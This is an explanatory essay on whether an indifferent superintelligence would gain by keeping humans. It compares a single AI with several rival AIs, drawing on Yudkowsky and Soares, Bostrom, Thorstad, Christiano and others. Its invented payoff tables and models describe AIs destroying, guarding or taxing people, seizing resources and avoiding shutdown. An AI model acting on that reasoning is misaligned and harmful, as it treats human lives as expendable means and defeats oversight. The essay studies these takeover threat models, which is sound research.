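# Would superintelligent AI have reason to keep people? One AI compared with several rivals

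## What is the claim, and what terms does it need?

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. This follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 definition, quoted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), covers any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every field. Such an AI is misaligned if its goals give no weight, or the wrong weight, to human interests. A misaligned AI might not value people for their own sake, but it might still keep them because they are useful. Their usefulness may depend on how many such AIs there are.

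The argument is that a superintelligence with no rivals might have no use for people, since it could do their work better and with fewer resources, and could use the land, energy and materials they live on for its own goals. But if several superintelligences with different goals and similar power coexisted, each could gain from having human groups on its side, or lose if those groups joined a rival. On this view, the most valuable groups would be those whose conduct an AI can predict.

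Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accept the argument about a single AI but reject the one about several. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they argue that for almost any goal an AI could have, people are not the best means to it. On rivals, they reply in *What if there are lots of different AIs?* that a thousand AIs with slightly different strange goals are no better than one, and that people would last only if at least some of those AIs specifically wanted them to flourish. Yudkowsky and Soares are asking what it would take to secure a permanent place for happy, healthy and free people. The argument about rivals claims only that AIs would have reason to keep people, which doesn't mean they would keep them well, just as a farmer can keep cows without caring much how they feel.

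### Indifference, hostility and usefulness

Indifference means neither wishing people harm nor valuing them for their own sake. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) quotes Yudkowsky's best-known line on it, "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you". Yudkowsky goes on to say that people are made of atoms the AI could use for something else. In an exchange posted by the economist Bryan Caplan (2016), Yudkowsky said in economists' terms that leaving people alive has an opportunity cost.

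People could die from indifference, without anyone intending to kill them. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts imagined extinctions by whether they involve an intent to kill. In its story without that intent, robots become the main producers and consumers in the world economy, farmland comes to earn more from solar panels and machinery than from crops, pollution that is harmless to machines builds up, and most people starve.

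Indifference also covers killing on purpose, which the taxonomy puts in a different category. An AI that killed a town's people to use the land, or to keep a rival from taking the town, would intend the deaths but could still be indifferent, because the deaths would only be a means to something else. A hostile AI would accept a loss to harm people even when it gained nothing else by doing so. The argument about rivals leaves out hostile AIs, since a strong enough aim of harming people would outweigh any use the AI had for them.

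To an indifferent AI, people can have only instrumental value, the value a thing has as a means to some other goal. Soares gives the example of horses, whose numbers fell dramatically once there were cars. The horses that remain are there because some people enjoy having them around. Cows remain, in Soares's view, because people do not yet know how to turn the same matter into something more useful. Instrumental value therefore lasts only until the use ends or a better substitute turns up. Similarly, a commenter on the transcript of *When does competition lead to recognisable values?* (2025), a talk by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, writes that parties who cooperate because it benefits them will turn on their allies when it no longer does.

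A human group is a strategic asset to an AI if the group's support, output or position affects how the AI fares against its rivals. A lone AI has no rivals, so people can't have this kind of instrumental value to it. A group is predictable if an AI can forecast with confidence how the group will respond to a given treatment. A predictable group need not be docile. It may have a conditional policy, which is a known rule of response such as cooperating only with those who keep their agreements, and an AI can then forecast the group's refusal as easily as its help.

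### What counts as one AI

Counting AIs is harder than counting people. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a householder in 2030 who lets an AI agent speed up the home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out many small, cheap agents built on a third company's model. Three months later the FBI is at the door, because the home network has been running through a defence contractor's. The original agent and its copies might be one agent or eighteen, and it is unclear whether the other companies' models should be counted too.

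Arbel and colleagues distinguish one AI from another by its goals, rather than by model or running instance, because a cluster of copies may share identical goals, have competing ones, or show some mixture. They use goals because a legal penalty deters only if it sets back the goals of the agent that did the wrong. They add that this does not depend on AIs being conscious. Nor does an AI need to be conscious to "gain" from keeping people, which here means that keeping them would advance its goals.

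The same reasoning applies to offers as to penalties. A human group can bargain with its help only if another AI with different goals would also benefit from that help. If two copies have the same goals, neither has a reason to care which of them the group works for. Yudkowsky and Soares use much the same test in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, where AI instances that all work toward the same end are parts of one AI. By this test, a million copies of a model with one shared goal are a single AI, while two copies count as separate AIs if their goals have diverged enough to make them compete.

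The blogger xuenay (2016) treats several AIs with shared goals as a separate scenario from both a single AI and a group of rivals, and considers it most likely to arise when one developer makes them all. It is separate because such AIs might not be superintelligent individually but could still be superhuman at coordinating. This distinction matters for how an AI might come to power, but much less for whether people could play one AI off against another, since they could not do that with a single AI or with several that share goals.

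In the single-AI scenario, one AI, or many copies with the same goals, has no rival able to stop it. In the multi-AI scenario, several AIs with different goals and comparable power coexist. The literature usually calls these scenarios "unipolar" and "multipolar". A scenario with a weak AI that has its own goals still counts as single-AI, because the leading AI can disregard the weak one.

### From the singleton to "AI polytheism"

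The older word for the single-AI scenario is "singleton", which originally had a broader meaning. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, and so could a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Many independent agents could also form one without a ruler if they all held the same basic values or all enforced the same moral code on one another.

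Bostrom saw advantages in a singleton, mainly that it could stop arms races and other failures of coordination. He also saw drawbacks, including the loss of several protections that people have in a world of many states. A badly run state may fall behind its competitors, other states may intervene, and some of its people may leave. A bad singleton has no competitors, and the people under it have nowhere else to go. When there are several AIs, the counterpart of emigration is exit, which means people's ability to move themselves or their output from one AI's reach to another's.

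In a January 2026 blog essay, Beren Millidge contrasts "AI monotheism", in which one AI ends up in control of everything, with "AI polytheism", in which many AIs of roughly equal power persist in some kind of equilibrium, or at least for a long period. Millidge observes that most discussion assumed a single winner until recently, and that more people began to argue for or assume polytheism once several companies were closely matched.

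The labels are a little older. Millidge used both in the December 2025 talk, and the investor Balaji Srinivasan spoke of a "polytheistic model" two years earlier in *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Srinivasan meant something different, though. In his essay *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*, he expects a balance of power among "human/AI fusions", so each AI has its own people from the start. In Millidge's version, the AIs compete in their own right, and whether they would have any place for people is an open question.

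Millidge also divides polytheism into two kinds. An oligopoly has a small number of distinct AIs, few enough to study with game theory. A "fully diluted" world has almost infinitely many, and can be studied with the tools that economics and evolutionary theory apply to large populations. The argument about human allies is easiest to make for an oligopoly, where one group's choice of side can make a noticeable difference. In the talk, Millidge said there is a big gap between being "more powerful than anybody" and being "more powerful than everybody". An AI that could beat any one rival may still lose to several together. A human group is pivotal if it can turn a losing coalition into a winning one by joining it.

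Rivalry among AIs need not last, and how long it would last is a large question. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that several AIs might avoid costly competition by jointly building one successor to represent their combined goals, or by merging. Such an agreement is a settlement, meaning one that replaces competition among AIs with a division of resources or a merger. A merger leads back to the single-AI scenario. After a division, the AIs still have different goals, but they would no longer have a use for a human group that had only helped them win the contest.

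### Keep, leave or clear away

The following comparison is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose an indifferent AI has a human group within its reach and has three options.

Keeping the group is worth u − k, where u is what the group contributes to the AI's goals and k is what the AI gives up to maintain and guard it. Leaving the group alone is worth 0 to an AI without rivals, and −d to an AI with rivals if one of them gains the group, where d is the resulting loss. Clearing the group away is worth m − x, where m is the value of the resources this frees and x is what the AI gives up to do it. The AI takes the option with the highest value, and what happens to the people affects that choice only through these quantities.

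The 0 depends on the assumption that the group cannot create a rival by itself. Soares doubts that an AI could count on this, because people who had just built one superintelligence might build another.

Let u = 2, k = 3, d = 4 and m = 1. The group contributes less than it takes to keep, so its contribution alone doesn't justify keeping it. The table shows the results for a group that is easy to destroy (x = 0.5) and one that is hard to destroy (x = 3), assuming that where there are rivals, one of them will gain a group left alone.

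| Situation | Keep | Leave | Clear away | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rivals, x = 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | Clear away |
| No rivals, x = 3 | −1 | 0 | −2 | Leave |
| Rivals, x = 0.5 | −1 | −4 | 0.5 | Clear away |
| Rivals, x = 3 | −1 | −4 | −2 | Keep |

When destroying the group takes few resources, an AI does so whether or not it has rivals. When it takes many, an AI without rivals ignores the group, but an AI with rivals keeps it at a loss of 1 to avoid a loss of 4 if a rival took it. Similarly, a company sometimes pays an employee it hardly needs so that a competitor cannot hire them. The expected loss from ignoring the group is 4 multiplied by the chance that a rival takes it, so keeping the group is the better choice whenever that chance is above one in four.

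Being ignored by an AI is not safe, even for a group that would take a lot of resources to destroy. Soares points out that an AI that enclosed the sun to collect its energy would freeze the biosphere without having to touch anybody. An AI that was keeping the group would have a reason to prevent this, unlike one that was ignoring it. Rivalry protects the group by giving an AI a reason to keep it rather than ignore it, but only where destroying it would take a lot of resources.

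With these numbers, an AI without rivals destroys the group when x is below 1, and an AI with rivals does so when x is below 2. Rivalry therefore makes things worse for the group when x is between 1 and 2. At x = 1.5, for example, destroying the group is worth −0.5, so an AI without rivals leaves it alone. An AI with rivals destroys the group to keep the others from getting it, because keeping the group is worth −1 and losing it is worth −4.

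If rivalry changes only the value of leaving, it can never save a group that a lone AI would have destroyed. To save the group that takes 0.5 to destroy, another number has to change. Rivalry might raise u, because help against an opponent is worth something only when there is an opponent, and above u = 3.5 keeping the group is the best option. It might raise x if other AIs would defend the group or retaliate for its loss, and here the threshold is 2. Predictability could lower k, since a group whose behavior an AI can forecast may need less guarding. Below k = 1.5 the group is worth keeping even to an AI with no rivals, provided that the group can still contribute 2.

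## Why might a single superintelligence have no use for people?

The argument that a single superintelligence would have no use for people starts from the claim that almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, materials and computing power. It also depends on people's work being worth less to the AI than the resources they need.

### Resources, and who else could do the work

The first step comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that highly capable AIs of almost any design would have reason to preserve themselves, protect their current goals and amass resources. In 2012 Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because those means help with so many different ends. In *Instrumental Convergence*, a page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and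 Soares compare such agents to drivers, who have many destinations but almost all have to stop for fuel sometimes.

The usual example is Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an AI that isn't hostile to people but turns as much matter as it can into paperclips because making them is its only goal. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) recalls a similar example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which an AI, also not hostile to people, uses up the Earth to build computers that search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem in mathematics.

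Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an AI would take the Earth's resources as well as those in space, unless taking them used more resources than it gained. They are answering the common objection that space holds far more energy and matter than the Earth does, so an AI could go there and leave people alone. They estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on it holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy. By those figures, burning everything alive on a piece of land yields only as much energy as about ten days of sunlight, so in the long run the AI would gain much more from the land than from what lives on it.

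In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that people would be worth keeping for their work, and they give two examples from existing AI. In chess, a person paired with a program plays better than the person alone but worse than the program alone. Doctors working with an AI often make worse diagnoses than the AI makes without them. These are narrow tasks, so they don't prove much about work in general. But they show that a person's help can make the result worse once the machine is far enough ahead, and a superintelligence is by definition far ahead at nearly everything.

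Yudkowsky and Soares dispute the view that human advice would stay valuable because diverse perspectives are helpful. They argue that even if a superintelligence benefited from varied advice, it could design many kinds of AI mind, which could differ from one another far more than people do and would take much less energy to run. Their argument is weaker for knowledge about people themselves, which a newly designed mind wouldn't have. But an AI might get that knowledge without keeping anyone alive. Soares grants that it might scan people's brains before killing them, in case it later met aliens who would pay for the scans.

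An AI would have no reason to keep people for their usefulness if something else would do the job better. If it wanted electricity, for example, it would be better off running its power plants without people.

An AI might still not bother to destroy people who were only in its way. But people might also build a second superintelligence, a risk Soares raised. He thinks killing them would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this. One reply is that a superintelligence could easily watch them, since even several AI guards per person would need few resources compared with what the person needs to live.

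In the earlier illustration, leaving a group alone was worth 0 to an AI without rivals. If the risk of a second superintelligence lowers this to −1.5 and the other numbers stay the same, the AI still destroys a group that is easy to destroy. If the group is hard to destroy, leaving it alone is worth −1.5, destroying it −2, and keeping it under guard −1, so the AI keeps it under guard. Soares's point is therefore a reason for the AI not to ignore people, but whether it kills or guards them depends on which takes fewer resources.

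### The Benson-Tilsen and Soares model

Benson-Tilsen and Soares put the argument about resources into mathematical form. Their model has one agent and a universe divided into regions. Each region is in some state, and at every step the agent chooses an action for each region, using resources from a common pool. An action may use up resources, preserve them or produce new ones. The agent tries to make its utility as large as possible, and this is the sum of separate amounts for the final state of each region:

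U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ has the same value whatever state the region is in. The argument about people concerns the region they live in.

A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in a region that gives back whatever resources it uses and produces some new ones, as when solar panels generate more energy than it took to make them. The main theorem concerns an agent that is indifferent to a region containing a cheap lunch. Suppose the cheap lunch would supply the resources for a plan that yields more utility than the agent could get from all the other regions without resources from this one. If the plan also leaves enough resources free for the cheap lunch to use, then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region.

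If the new resources would not improve on the agent's best plan, a weaker theorem applies. At least one optimal strategy takes the resources, but others may not, since the agent does equally well either way. Another theorem covers an agent that cares somewhat about the region. If the region's state can change the agent's utility by at most Δ, the agent still takes resources from it whenever the better plan for the other regions is worth more than u + Δ.

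The paper illustrates this with a "Bit Universe", in which every region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it permanently and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit of energy to flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in certain regions.

Suppose there are two regions of three bits each. People live in region h, which is 010, and the agent cares only about the other region, which is 000. If the agent leaves h alone, the best it can do is burn one bit of the other region and flip another, for a utility of 1. If it burns all of h, it can flip all three zeros, for a utility of 3, so it burns h. If the agent also places a value of 1.5 on h staying exactly as it is, leaving h alone is worth 2.5, and the agent still burns it. If that value is 2.5, leaving h alone is worth 3.5, and h survives.

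However, an agent can care about a region without caring about the people in it. In the paper's version, an agent that cares about region h wants 1s there too, and it either sets to 1 or burns nearly every bit in h. People who liked their region as 010 would lose either way.

The theorems show only that the agent takes some resources from the region, which it might do without hurting anybody, for instance by putting solar panels in an empty desert. The informal argument's stronger conclusion, that people die, follows only if taking more stays worthwhile until too little is left for them to live on. The model also assumes that the agent always finds the best plan, can act in each region independently, and is separate from the world it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge these simplifications and claim only that a sufficiently powerful AI that roughly maximizes utility would very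 likely strip the same regions if it could work out how.

In this model, trade is just another way to get resources. Even if people had a comparative advantage, the agent would trade with them only while trading yielded more than taking what they have. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think trading would stop once the agent was much more powerful than all of humanity. The model can include other AIs only if the agent can already predict what they will do, so it fits a single AI much better than a contest between rivals.

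### Does an AI pursue whatever would be useful to it?

An AI might not pursue power even if power would help it reach its goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. Showing that power is useful for many goals doesn't show that many agents would pursue it, let alone that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently, as the argument for catastrophe requires. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly note that states seek power without destroying all their competitors, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

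In both examples, some other value restrains the pursuit of power. An indifferent AI has no such value concerning people. The objection is therefore mainly a reason to doubt that AIs will be indifferent, and is less relevant to what an indifferent AI would do. However, an indifferent AI could have modest goals. One that only wanted to keep a single computer running for a century might need very little of the Earth, although it would still have a reason to guard against anyone who could switch the computer off.

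Thorstad also criticises a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between states, each with a reward. They shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way and count how often each choice is best. Choices that keep more options open tend to be best more often. Shutdown leads to a single state that the agent can never leave, so avoiding shutdown is best under most ways of assigning the rewards.

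Thorstad's counterexample replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. By the same method of counting rewards, most agents would go to Dreamland and stay there. Either this conclusion is right and there is an easy way to make AIs safe, or it is absurd and that method is a poor guide to what agents will do.

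Thorstad objects that agents don't get their values at random. There are many more ways to harm an old woman at a crossing than to help her across, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her. The same objection applies to Yudkowsky and Soares's remark that there are far more scenarios in which an AI does something else than scenarios in which it builds a flourishing human civilization. The remark is true, but we can't infer much from it without knowing how training selects among those scenarios.

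Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis. Tarsney treats power as the ability to bring about a wide range of prospects, where a prospect gives the probability of each possible outcome. If one situation offers every prospect that another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the first, because the extra prospects cannot hurt it and it might want one of them.

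Real choices are rarely that simple. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and the agent has two options. Option A lets it rule out any one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An agent that cares only about avoiding one outcome prefers A, which rules it out, while an agent that cares only about reaching one outcome prefers B, which gives it a 1/4 chance instead of 1/9. Without knowing what the agent wants, nobody can predict its choice by asking which option gives it more power.

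This problem mostly goes away for an AI that has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. The power to bring about almost any outcome is better for the AI than almost any alternative, unless it already expects to get most of what it wants or would lose a lot by trying. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be a better guide to what such an AI will do than to what an AI among many strong agents will do. That supports treating the single-AI scenario separately.

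An agent can have power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's, though. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings. People who never opposed an AI would be like these friends, except that they would still use land and energy.

Other philosophers have questioned other parts of the thesis. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that it needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Thorstad also cites Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people might reduce an AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply, as they do about varied advice, that the AI could build other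 agents.

### Minds with many goals

Francis Heylighen (2026) objects in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that real intelligence does not work by maximizing a single quantity. People and other animals act on many partial values, such as hunger and fear, which take priority in different circumstances and limit one another. Heylighen thinks that any real intelligence needs something like this, because there are too many possible plans for a computer to compare them all. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences.

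The problem is much harder outside chess. An AI that set out to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider rust, termites, floods and burrowing rodents, and then how its remedies might interfere with one another. A prior sense of what is relevant makes the problem manageable. Heylighen argues that language models get this sense from human writing and absorb human values along with it.

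This is a good argument against a perfect optimizer, but an AI could displace people without being one. Chess programs beat the best human players without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences, and people have driven many species to extinction without a complete plan or a single goal. Even an AI with a thousand goals might have none about people, and more resources might help with every one.

Heylighen's point about human writing is more serious, but it too is a reason to doubt that AIs will be indifferent. He accepts that AIs able to copy themselves without human help could evolve their own values, and might then compete with people for electricity.

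### How much care would be enough?

An AI with many goals might have a weak one in people's favour. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that this could be enough to save them, because the AI would give up so little by sparing them. He guesses that it would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone, and that keeping the Earth habitable would slow its expansion by about a month.

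In the theorem that allows for some care, an AI takes resources from the region where people live if the gain is greater than Δ, the most that it cares about the region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares are right that the vast resources elsewhere give an indifferent AI no reason to spare the Earth. But those resources also make the Earth a tiny part of what the AI could have, so even a very small Δ might outweigh the gain from taking it.

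*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, a later collection of the exchange, reprints Christiano's case for expecting such a preference. He defines kindness as caring about what existing weak agents want for themselves. He thinks people would collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources on this, so he finds it strange to be confident that AIs would spend less than a trillionth. He also argues that the messier an AI's preferences are, the more likely some small part of them is to be kind, and that there is almost no selection pressure against so little kindness.

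Yudkowsky answers that human kindness depended on many accidents, such as people's need to trade favours and their use of empathy to understand one another. Christiano replies that having many separate causes makes kindness look less unusual, since other minds would probably have some causes of their own. AIs, for example, learn by imitating people, and being kind to people helps them do well in training.

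Christiano finds one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human preferences when people's ancestors were not very intelligent, but developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. If kindness were a real disadvantage in training, training would eventually remove it.

Soares accepts that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way, but he doubts that it would do so in the right way. An AI might grant people's wishes in a way that only the most careful people would survive. It is also unclear whether satisfying a baby's preferences would include letting it grow up.

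An AI also wouldn't necessarily keep people just because doing so would take few resources. Soares says he might give $5 for all fish to have their preferences satisfied, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship. Similarly, an AI that cared slightly about people might prefer to turn them into something else. This AI corresponds to the agent in the Bit Universe that fills region h with 1s. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an existing AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time isn't necessarily 95 percent nice, and might not give people any share of its resources later.

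Neither side is certain. Soares was not sure that he would put his confidence above 90 percent, and Christiano thinks there is about an even chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that if AIs had effectively all the power, did not care about people and had no outside incentive to spare them, everyone would die, probably as a byproduct of industrial expansion. But the AIs might care a little, or aliens might reward them for keeping people alive. Given these possibilities, the *Notes* put the chance of human extinction after an AI takeover at about 25 percent, and the expected share of living people who would die at about half. These figures are guesses, and they depend heavily on how likely AIs are to care slightly about people and what form that care would take.

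None of this gives a lone AI a use for people. Christiano hopes it would spare them because it cared about them a little and sparing them would take almost none of its resources. He thinks people are more likely to die because powerful AIs are fighting one another. A delay of a few days would hardly matter to an AI that had already won, but an AI that was still fighting could lose a large share of what there was to win.

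## Could a single superintelligence still gain by keeping people?

Even an AI that did everything better than people might gain by leaving some of the work to them. This is the usual economic argument that it would keep them, and it rests on the economist David Ricardo's 1817 theory of comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than the other party does. Ricardo showed that two parties can both gain by specialising and trading, even if one is better at making everything.

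### Trading and taking

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a short online essay, gives an example with hamburgers and cat videos. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either one, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. With the energy needed to make one video, the person could make one hamburger and the AI could make four, so both gain if each video trades for more than one hamburger and fewer than four. If the person makes a video and trades it for two of the AI's hamburgers, the person gets the hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets the video for 10 joules instead of 20.

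The AI saves 10 joules on each video it buys. Taking the person's 10,000 joules would gain it a thousand times as much, enough to make 500 videos. So if the AI would lose only the trade by failing, it should try to take the energy whenever its chance of success is above one in a thousand. Comparative advantage therefore makes trade attractive only if something already prevents the AI from taking what the person has.

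Countries often trade with weaker neighbours rather than invade them. According to the essay, this is because much of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which a war would damage, and because one country is rarely better than another at everything. Governments also have to persuade their own citizens to fight. None of these reasons would hold back a lone superintelligence that had machines to do the work.

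Ricardo's theorem also compares trading with being left alone. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, another online essay, points out that the theorem therefore requires each party to be free to refuse. Suppose a dictator of England conquered Portugal and put everyone there to work. The dictator would still gain by having each country make what it was comparatively good at, but whether the Portuguese gained would depend on how much the dictator left them. Similarly, horses never agreed to work for their owners and could not opt out.

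The theorem shows who should make what, but it doesn't guarantee that people will earn enough to live on, even under free trade. In the hamburger example, the AI would never give more than 20 joules' worth of goods for a video, because it could make the video itself with 20 joules. The person can spend 10,000 joules on one only because they already own the energy. If they had to buy it from the AI, a video would earn back at most one five-hundredth of the energy it took to make.

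### The price of sunlight

People also use sunlight that an AI might want. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI surrounding the sun with solar collectors. If it left a gap so that light could reach the Earth, it would lose about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the energy it could collect, the same share as $77 of businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Yudkowsky argues that being rich doesn't make Arnault spend $77 on something he has no interest in.

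To buy the light, people would have to offer the AI something it valued more than the light and couldn't get elsewhere for less. Yudkowsky compares this to trying to sell Bernard Arnault a cookie for $77. He adds that the arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes everyone's labour continues to exist, but feeding a horse enough hay to keep it alive isn't always profitable.

If the AI did want people's labour, it could keep them alive with much less energy than the Earth receives from the Sun. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive uses about 800 gigawatts, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight reaching the Earth. Growing food takes much more energy than the food contains, but an AI could still grow people's food under artificial light with a small fraction of the energy it would gain by capturing the Earth's sunlight. Redwood Research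 observes that an AI with only a slight reason to keep people alive might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter.

The sunlight argument assumes that the AI wants as much energy as it can get. Yudkowsky doesn't expect developers to settle for an easygoing AI. If a company's AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Even a lazy AI might build a hard-working one to serve it, because that could take the least effort. But commercial pressure only affects which AIs get built, so it would no longer matter if an easygoing AI somehow came to power first and prevented anyone from building a rival.

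### Taxing instead of plundering

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) argues that an AI able to take everything might still do better by taking only part. In his model, the AI doesn't value human welfare. Its goal is to make something like paperclips, which requires zinc that people own. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it.

Thompson first supposes that people can still punish theft, for instance by cutting off the AI's electricity. The AI then buys the zinc, provided that people would lose less by punishing it than by putting up with the theft. He then considers progressively worse cases for people. In one, they can't punish the AI but can flee to a rival. In the next, they can't flee either, because one AI is far stronger than any other or because the AIs collude.

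The single-AI scenario draws on the economist Mancur Olson's work on autocrats. A ruler who expects to keep taking from the same people has what Olson called an encompassing interest in what they produce. If the ruler takes everything this year, people have less reason to produce anything next year, and perhaps less equipment to do it with.

Let S be the AI's gain from plundering people now, s its gain in each later year after plundering them, and T its yearly gain from taxing them instead. Thompson assumes that S > T > s. The AI never buys the zinc, because buying it would gain the AI even less than s. The AI's patience, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one unit received a year from now. An AI with a δ of 0.9 values ten units next year as much as nine units today.

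Taxing people forever is worth

T + δT + δ²T + … = T/(1 − δ)

Plundering them is worth S in the first year and s in every year after that:

S + δs + δ²s + … = S + δs/(1 − δ)

The AI does at least as well by taxing when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S(1 − δ) + δs, which rearranges to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right-hand side is what the AI gives up this year by not plundering. The left-hand side is the present value of the future takings it loses if it plunders now. Dividing by S − s gives the minimum patience at which the AI does at least as well by taxing as by plundering, (S − T)/(S − s).

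Suppose plundering yields 10 now and taxing yields 4 a year. The table uses these invented numbers to show how the result depends on s. The two middle columns give the totals for an AI with δ = 0.9.

| Yearly gain after plunder (s) | Value of taxing | Value of plundering | Least δ at which taxing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 19 | 0.67 |
| 3.9 | 40 | 45.1 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 40 | 55 | None |

If plundering people ruins them as producers, so that s is 1, even a rather impatient AI taxes them. If s is 3.9, only an extremely patient AI taxes them. If s is greater than T, the AI plunders them however patient it is, because it gains more by plundering both now and in every later year.

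Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it has no natural lifespan and can keep backups of itself. But δ also depends on what the AI could do with the zinc in the meantime, so even an AI that doesn't mind waiting could lose by it. If it could double its resources every year by investing them, a unit next year would be worth half a unit now, and δ would be 0.5. That is too low for taxing to be worthwhile, even when s is 1.

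Thompson also suggests that the AI might commit to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, because people who trusted the limit would produce more. Rulers have sometimes done this. But nobody could enforce the limit on a lone AI, so people could trust the limit only while the AI clearly benefited from keeping it.

### How hard are people to replace?

In Thompson's model, s is low because people produce less after they have lost everything. But an AI that had taken the mines could also work them itself. Its yearly gain after plundering people would then include the output of its own machines and anything it made from the land and sunlight that people used to need.

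Thompson argues that a superintelligence could gain from keeping people because of comparative advantage. Even if the AI were better than people at producing zinc, it might prefer to use its computing power for something harder, such as designing spacecraft, and leave the zinc to them. However, the AI could instead build simple mining machines that needed very little human labor or computing power. The relevant comparison is between people and the machine that could do their job with the fewest resources, including what each needs to keep running.

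Building those machines might take a lot of resources at first. Suppose the AI needs 20 units of resources to build machines that raise s to 5. With a δ of 0.9, plundering people and replacing them is then worth 55 − 20 = 35, less than the 40 from taxing them. If the machines take only 10 units, replacing people is worth 45 and the AI does it. An AI that expected the machines to take fewer resources later could tax people until then and replace them afterwards. Thompson's model includes only taxing people forever and plundering them at once, so it leaves out this third plan, which may be the most likely.

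It is unclear how long people would be hard to replace. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI will become self-sufficient, meaning that if every human died, AIs could still run the mines, factories and power plants they depended on and keep increasing their own numbers. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median forecast is fifty years, with less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years and a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

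Lee's main reason is that human bodies are hard to match. Hands have many touch sensors and can apply just the right force, and a person can work for decades with little more than food and rest. A robot that can do the same job may not be worth using if it has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor. Lee also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories.

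Cotra thinks software holds robots back more than their bodies do. Companies have a strong incentive to train AIs on the unwritten knowledge, since automating chip production would be very profitable, and an AI that learned quickly could work out the rest by trial and error. She says a superintelligence might not need humanoid robots if it could design tiny self-copying machines, perhaps made partly of biological material. Lee grants that enough smart AI would probably find some way to replace people, but he thinks it could take decades.

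Cotra and Lee forecast what will happen as AI develops, whereas a superintelligence would start with much greater abilities. This supports Cotra's view of unwritten knowledge, which a superintelligence might rediscover quickly. Greater ability matters less for mining, construction and repair, where even a perfect plan takes time to carry out. A lone AI could therefore need people for some years after it came to power, but it would be unlikely to still need them after a century of building replacements.

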